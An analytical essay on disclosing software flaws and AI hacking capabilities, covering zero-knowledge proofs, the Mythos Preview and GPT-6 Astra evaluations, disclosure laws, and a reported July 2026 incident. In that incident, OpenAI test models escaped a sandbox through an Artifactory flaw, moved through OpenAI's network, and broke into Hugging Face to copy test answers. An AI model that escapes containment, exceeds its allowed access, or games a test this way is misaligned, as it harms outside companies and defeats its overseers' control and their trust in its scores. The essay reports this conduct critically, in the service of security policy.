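Willis introduced the list in 2025 mainly to help companies that build other people's components into their products. A phone maker that sees a component on the list can ask about the fix and prepare to test it. It couldn't do this if the list contained only fingerprints. tptacek, a user of Hacker News, compared the list to researchers' older practice of announcing a flaw in a named product along with the fingerprint of their report. Project Zero could also add a fingerprint, which wouldn't help attackers but would let people check later that the report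 hadn't changed.

One objection is that the list shows attackers where to look, which matters more now that AI agents can find a flaw from a rumour. Suppose one small program in 20 contains a serious flaw that a model can find for $2,000 (both numbers are invented). An attacker who picks programs at random would spend $40,000 per flaw on average, compared with $2,000 for one who picks from the list.

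Knowing only that a bug is somewhere in macOS saves an attacker almost no work, so a lab could publicly name large products, as Project Zero does. For small products, it could publish only a fingerprint and privately warn the companies that use those products.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that people might panic if they heard about a flaw without hearing how serious it was. He also worried that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. One of his readers replied that half the flaws then on Project Zero's list were in Google's own products. The best protection against favouritism is that Project Zero lists every flaw it reports, so it can't single out Google's rivals. An AI lab that sells security tools should also list every flaw it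 reports.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the photo program, the statement could be "we have a photo that crashes version 3.2". The lab writes a checker, a program that opens a photo in a simulated copy of version 3.2 and reports whether the copy crashes. It publishes the checker but keeps the photo secret. It then runs the checker on the photo, using software that produces a proof that the run ended in a crash.

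In one common design, the software records every step of the run and encodes the record so that a single false step would cause errors throughout much of it. The lab commits to the record with a hash, and the hash determines which few places the lab must open for inspection. The lab can't choose convenient places, because any change to the record changes the hash and therefore the places. If each check has an even chance of exposing a false record, a false record will pass 40 checks about once in a trillion tries. Random values mixed into the record keep the opened places from revealing the photo.

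The statement being proved still names the program, so publishing the proof before a patch gives attackers the same clue as Project Zero's list. Making the proof also takes far more computation than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for something as large as a browser. Most flaws don't need a proof, because the maintainer has to see the full report anyway and can tell the public whether the flaw is real.

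### Google's secret circuit

Often no single maintainer can vouch for an attack on encryption. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing team published a new estimate of the resources needed to break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The attack would take at most 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits, or qubits, and 90 million Toffoli gates, which are an especially resource-intensive kind of operation. A second version of the attack used 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates.

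Google withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of quantum operations. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that a zero-knowledge proof let others verify the estimate without seeing details that would help an attacker. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first use of such a proof to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly, but Succinct makes the proof software and has an incentive to promote it.

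The checker ran the secret circuit on 9,024 sample inputs, according to a summary by the blogger zabuqasem. It tested whether the circuit correctly added points on the curve, a step the attack repeats many times. It made public only upper limits on the circuit's size. If the circuit were wrong on one input in 1,000, it would pass all 9,024 random tests only about once in 8,000 tries. If it were wrong on one in 10,000, it would pass 41% of the time. So the proof allows for rare mistakes, which would hardly matter to an attacker. The proof also can't show how soon anyone will build a suitable quantum computer or how fast it will run.

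Symbolic Software (2026) called the approach reasonable in principle for a disclosure problem with no good precedent. But about two weeks after Google published, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof using memory and logic mistakes in Google's code. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how Google's original verifier accepted the false claim that Trail of Bits had a circuit with fewer qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims still stand.

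The checker had ordinary software flaws, including memory-handling mistakes like the one in the photo program. A lab that uses such a proof should therefore publish the checker early and pay people to attack it before asking anyone to rely on the result.

Google's circuit didn't stay secret for long. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others reproduced and improved on it in two months. The proof may have helped them, because it showed that a circuit of that size existed. This did no immediate harm, since no existing quantum computer could run the attack. But a lab that wants to hide a usable attack for years should expect a public proof to prompt others to look for it.

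If an attack already works on ordinary computers, a lab can prove it more simply. An RSA key depends on the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can break the key. An outsider could create a new key and ask the lab to find the primes. A correct answer would prove the claim without revealing the method. This wouldn't work for the photo program, because whoever supplied the test computer could save a copy of the photo. The US agencies that warned about encryption in December could prove their claim this way if their attack is practical, but they would have to reveal which encryption method it breaks.

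## How much to say about what a model can do

A lab can prove that one flaw is real without revealing how many more its model could find. To learn that, people need a capability report, a published account from a lab or evaluator of what a model can do. The relevant abilities here are finding and exploiting flaws.

A capability report can reveal what a model can do, the evidence for it, and the method used to test it. Suppose a lab finds that a model can take over some photo programs without human help. The evidence is that the model took over 12 of the 100 programs tested, along with an example of a flaw that the maintainer has since fixed. The method is the instructions, tools and budget that would let someone else repeat the test. The lab can publish the finding and the total of 12 without naming any program that is still exposed, but an attacker with a similar model could use the method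 to find all 12.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it wasn't selling. Carlini and colleagues published a separate account of the model's hacking ability.

They said plainly that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user asked. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

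The evidence was harder to publish, because nearly all the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues explained a few of the patched ones in detail, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that let a stranger take full control of a file server. For most of the others, they gave only the type of product, sometimes with a fingerprint of the report.

Carlini and colleagues also demonstrated the model's skill without exposing anyone new to attack. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues explained two of these exploits step by step, since patches for the flaws had been out for more than a year. The model wrote one of the two in less than a day for under $2,000. The drawback of using old flaws is that in a few cases Mythos Preview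 referred to published explanations of them.

They also reported some failures. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model hadn't managed to exploit any flaw over a network. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

### Successes without error rates

According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the public had seen a "highlight reel" and couldn't tell how often the model had reported flaws that didn't exist. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a similar complaint that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear.

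Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure, the 89% agreement between the model and outside experts, measures how well the model rates a flaw's severity. It doesn't measure how many of the model's raw findings were false, and Anthropic sent the experts the most serious findings first.

Carlini and colleagues could use a checking tool to confirm automatically that a program misused memory, and they had found no false alarms of this kind in FFmpeg. Anthropic had also sent Firefox's developers 112 such flaws found by an older model, Opus 4.6, and every one was real. But Carlini and colleagues admitted that they had no comparable check for mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as a login page letting someone in without a password, and they gave no error rate for them. Anthropic has since published a validity rate, but it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed.

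Carlini and colleagues also didn't say how many attempts Mythos Preview needed to write its 181 Firefox exploits, the most quoted result. If it made 250 attempts, it succeeded 72% of the time, and if it made 900, 20%. The improvement over Opus 4.6 is enormous either way, but a defender would want to know which figure is closer. According to a footnote, the tests ran without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hacked web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have to get through that as well.

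In May, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that examples are no substitute for precise measurements and published results from harder tests. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Its total rises to 226 if tasks in which it broke in through a different flaw are included. On ExploitBench, it gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. These results supported the announcement's main claim and included the failures that Schneier had wanted to see.

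### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether much cheaper models could find the flaws Anthropic had described. He founded AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding flaws. He isolated the faulty piece of FreeBSD code and gave it to eight models with an explanation of what the code did. All eight found the mistake, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of mistakes.

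After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then gave six models the old and repaired versions three times each. They caught the flaw in every run on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

Those false alarms matter a lot in a real search. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always catches the flaw but also flags two thirds of the sound functions will produce 667 reports, of which one is real. The error rate on ordinary functions is probably lower, because repaired code looks a lot like broken code and ordinary code does not. But even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false reports alongside the real one.

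*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort's models had far more help than Mythos Preview did, because they were given hints and code that someone had already chosen. Fort agrees that his tests don't show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish, but he argues that a good surrounding system can narrow the search for them. His results are good evidence that recognising a simple flaw no longer takes an expensive model, but weak evidence about searching a whole operating system. None of his models had to produce a working exploit.

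Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months after the announcement. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some of the disagreement came from people testing different versions of Mythos Preview under the same name. An early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic's partners received was much better. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but later reported that the partners' version did so in three of ten attempts.

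Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Anthropic's model was than older ones at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and more searching finds more flaws with any model. The developers of curl, who had already searched their code with other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages over older ones were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

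A fair comparison would give both models the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came close when they ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories. Mythos Preview caused 595 and took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. That suggests Mythos Preview found about twice as much per run, although each run may have cost more.

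### The Zero Energy test

AISI has published some of the clearest capability reports. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI warned that the network had no defenders and that there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

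AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger defences and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

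AISI also disclosed problems that made the result less impressive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks.

The table compares what the two reports gave readers.

| What a reader needs | Carlini and colleagues, on Mythos Preview | AISI, on GPT-6.2 Astra |
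|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Given for some tests, but not for the 181 Firefox exploits | 12, all successful |
| False alarms | None in FFmpeg, no rate for flaws that don't cause crashes | Not an issue, since the model had to break in |
| Human help | Usually none after the first request, though researchers helped extend some browser exploits | None, apart from the head start |
| Cost | Under $20,000 for a thousand OpenBSD runs, under $2,000 for one Linux exploit | Median of $168 |
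| An older model | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Conditions | No browser sandbox in the Firefox test | No defenders, safeguards off |

Even 12 successes in 12 attempts can overstate how reliable a model is. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Readers should also know how many runs never finished, since some of those might have been failures.

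A test with safeguards off shows what someone could do after getting around them or stealing the model. To judge the danger from the public version, a reader also needs to know how well the safeguards work. SecurityWeek reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI can ban people who keep trying.

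More realistic tests are harder to describe safely. An evaluator that plants an old weakness in a network can publish the whole attack. But in Zero Energy, the models found routes that AISI hadn't planned, and another company might have the same weakness. An evaluator can publish success rates and costs immediately, and leave out such routes until the companies responsible have fixed the weaknesses.

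Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* took this approach further by using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the most difficult group. Its predecessor solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels probably fit humans better than models. The results still give defenders a good idea of how much better the new model is, without identifying a flaw.

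### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, both with reduced refusals (OpenAI, 2026). The test computers had no direct internet connection and could install software only through an intermediary program called Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

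The models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might have the answers to the test. They used stolen passwords or keys and more previously unknown flaws to run commands on its servers, then copied the answers from its database. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the break-in the week before OpenAI publicly said that its models were responsible.

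People affected by an incident like this need different information.

| Who | What they need | What OpenAI had done by July 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A full record of what the models did, which flaws and passwords they used, and what they copied | Worked with the company on the investigation |
| Owners of other accounts the models used | Which account it was, how the models got in and what they did there | Begun notifying the services that host the accounts |
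| Artifactory's vendor | A complete report of the flaw | Reported it, along with others the models found during the review |
| Other companies using Artifactory | The product's name, and a patch or another defence | Named the product on July 28 |
| The public | Which models and controls were involved, and who else was affected | Published an account on July 21 and two updates |

Hugging Face should have received everything immediately. There was no reason for an embargo, because Hugging Face was responsible for the servers and the models had already broken into them. OpenAI also probably had better records than Hugging Face, since a lab can save every command its models run. OpenAI's July account didn't give the date when its security team first noticed the activity, so outsiders couldn't judge from it how quickly OpenAI warned anyone.

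The models had also used four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and a few more in other tests. They had found the login details in public, where anyone else could have found them too, so the account owners needed to know quickly. Telling the service isn't enough unless it passes the warning on to its customer.

The news that a lab's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company was more urgent to publish than the exact sequence of exploits, because other labs run similar tests and could check their own networks. OpenAI reasonably published preliminary findings and corrected them later. It first described Artifactory by its function, without naming it, which gave the vendor a week before attackers had a name to search for.

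OpenAI also had an interest in how people understood the incident. In its account, it admitted a serious failure of containment, but it also presented the break-in as evidence of its models' capability and invited defenders to apply for access to them. That is a good reason for outside review. OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike and arranged for two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The two groups planned to publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement. Readers should check whether OpenAI could edit those findings and whether the groups saw all the records.

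An incident like this can also make the test's capability report inaccurate. A model that steals the answers gets a high score for writing exploits it didn't write, but it has shown a different and perhaps more worrying ability. A lab should exclude such runs from the score and report them separately.

### Does a report help attackers?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* gives the general argument for withholding. It defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as a working exploit, or a general idea, because showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Simply drawing attention to a danger can also cause harm. Bostrom cites a memo in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its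 enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

By this argument, Anthropic's announcement could have done harm even without a single technical detail. Rival labs could learn from it that a model could write complete exploits by itself, and criminals could learn that such a model was worth stealing. The news that Google had a secret quantum circuit may have helped others reproduce it. Anthropic's announcement may likewise have encouraged Z.ai to train GLM-5.3 to find flaws, though we can't tell.

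But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for the announcement to have caused it. Labs already knew that models were improving at programming, and Anthropic hadn't trained its model specifically for hacking. Staying silent would probably have delayed competitors very little. Each announcement also draws less attention than the last, because criminals who have heard a dozen times that AI can hack learn almost nothing new from hearing it again.

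Defenders need to know how capable models are so they can plan. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models like Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived in about four. A company that acted on the warning at once had a few months to speed up its patching. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. That advice would have been harder to justify if the test had been secret.

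Policymakers use these reports too. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* based its recommendations for governments partly on Anthropic's own assessment. If that assessment had misstated the danger, governments might have restricted useful models for no reason or done too little. Anthropic was also asking people to accept that about 50 organisations should get the model before everyone else, which would have been hard to justify without explaining why.

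A lab can publish the level before it has complete evidence. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published stronger evidence later. The early warning gave defenders more time, and the definition let them understand what OpenAI was worried about.

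The method deserves the most caution, but how much depends on whether the model or the surrounding tools contributed more to the result. On ExploitBench, other models never gained full control with the standard tools, and one gained it in two of 41 cases with private tools. Mythos Preview gained it in 21 cases without private tools, so the model mattered far more than the tools in that test. Fort, however, argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model when searching for flaws. If he is right, publishing a powerful search system could help attackers with cheap models more than any statement about Mythos Preview would. He also says that Anthropic's published method is very close to what his company and others had already built.

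Before publishing its search system, a lab can test how much the system helps. It could run the system with a model that anyone can download and compare the results with those from a simple request. If the system doubles the number of serious flaws the model finds, the lab should share it only with defenders for a while. If it makes little difference, the lab may as well publish it.

Labs can follow the normal disclosure rules when they give examples of individual flaws. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, OpenAI identified a Chrome flaw that its model had found and Google had fixed. The model had also found other serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and an operating system kernel. OpenAI didn't name those products, but readers still learned what kinds of software the model could attack.

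### A warning from 2020

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the openness of software security. They proposed asking how much knowledge attackers would gain from a publication beyond what they could get anyway, whether attackers could use it, and whether defenders could find a remedy and get it to everyone who needed it. Software defenders often can, because a vendor can send the same patch to millions of machines, but no patch can stop people from believing fake text or images.

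Hacking models are closer to the old software case than to Shevlane and Dafoe's examples in how easily a remedy can be found. The flaws they find are ordinary ones that a maintainer can usually patch. Defenders can also run the model on their own code before releasing that code, so publishing what the model can do gives them information they can act on.

Getting patches to everyone has proved much harder. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch, and companies are often slow to install patches once they exist. Shevlane and Dafoe were right to warn against assuming that openness favours defence. In 2026 their warning applies even to software flaws, because attackers can now use a patch to build an attack faster than most people can install the patch.

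But their questions have different answers for different parts of a capability report. Attackers learn almost nothing usable from a success rate, and defenders can use it to plan. Publishing a search system might help attackers immediately, while defenders would have to wait for overworked maintainers to fix whatever it found. So their argument supports withholding some methods, but not hiding how capable a model is.

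### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all expect large AI developers to publish something about their models' dangerous abilities, but let them leave some of it out.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it follows the EU's AI Act |
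| What large developers publish | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of outside evaluators' role | A safety framework | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What they tell the authorities | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Full model reports, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five days |
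| What they may leave out in public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details on similar grounds, including trade secrets and public safety | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

California's law requires developers that redact information to say what kind they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years. This makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk, although outsiders still have to trust the explanation.

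The EU code has the best answer to the complaint that labs pick out their models' greatest successes to report. A full model report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each relevant test, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. However, these examples go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

The Hugging Face break-in exposes a gap in the rules on incidents. Under SB 53, an incident that causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage generally counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that this incident meets that test. A serious cyberattack by a model probably would count under the EU code. One of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes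 a model available to others. The public may therefore know least about a lab's most capable model.

These rules also don't require a lab to publish the number of attempts, the number of false alarms or the cost of each success. In April, Schneier on Security called for labs to be required to publish these figures. Lawmakers could require them without much danger, because they don't show an attacker which program to search. For the same reason, a lab could rarely claim that public safety required leaving them out.
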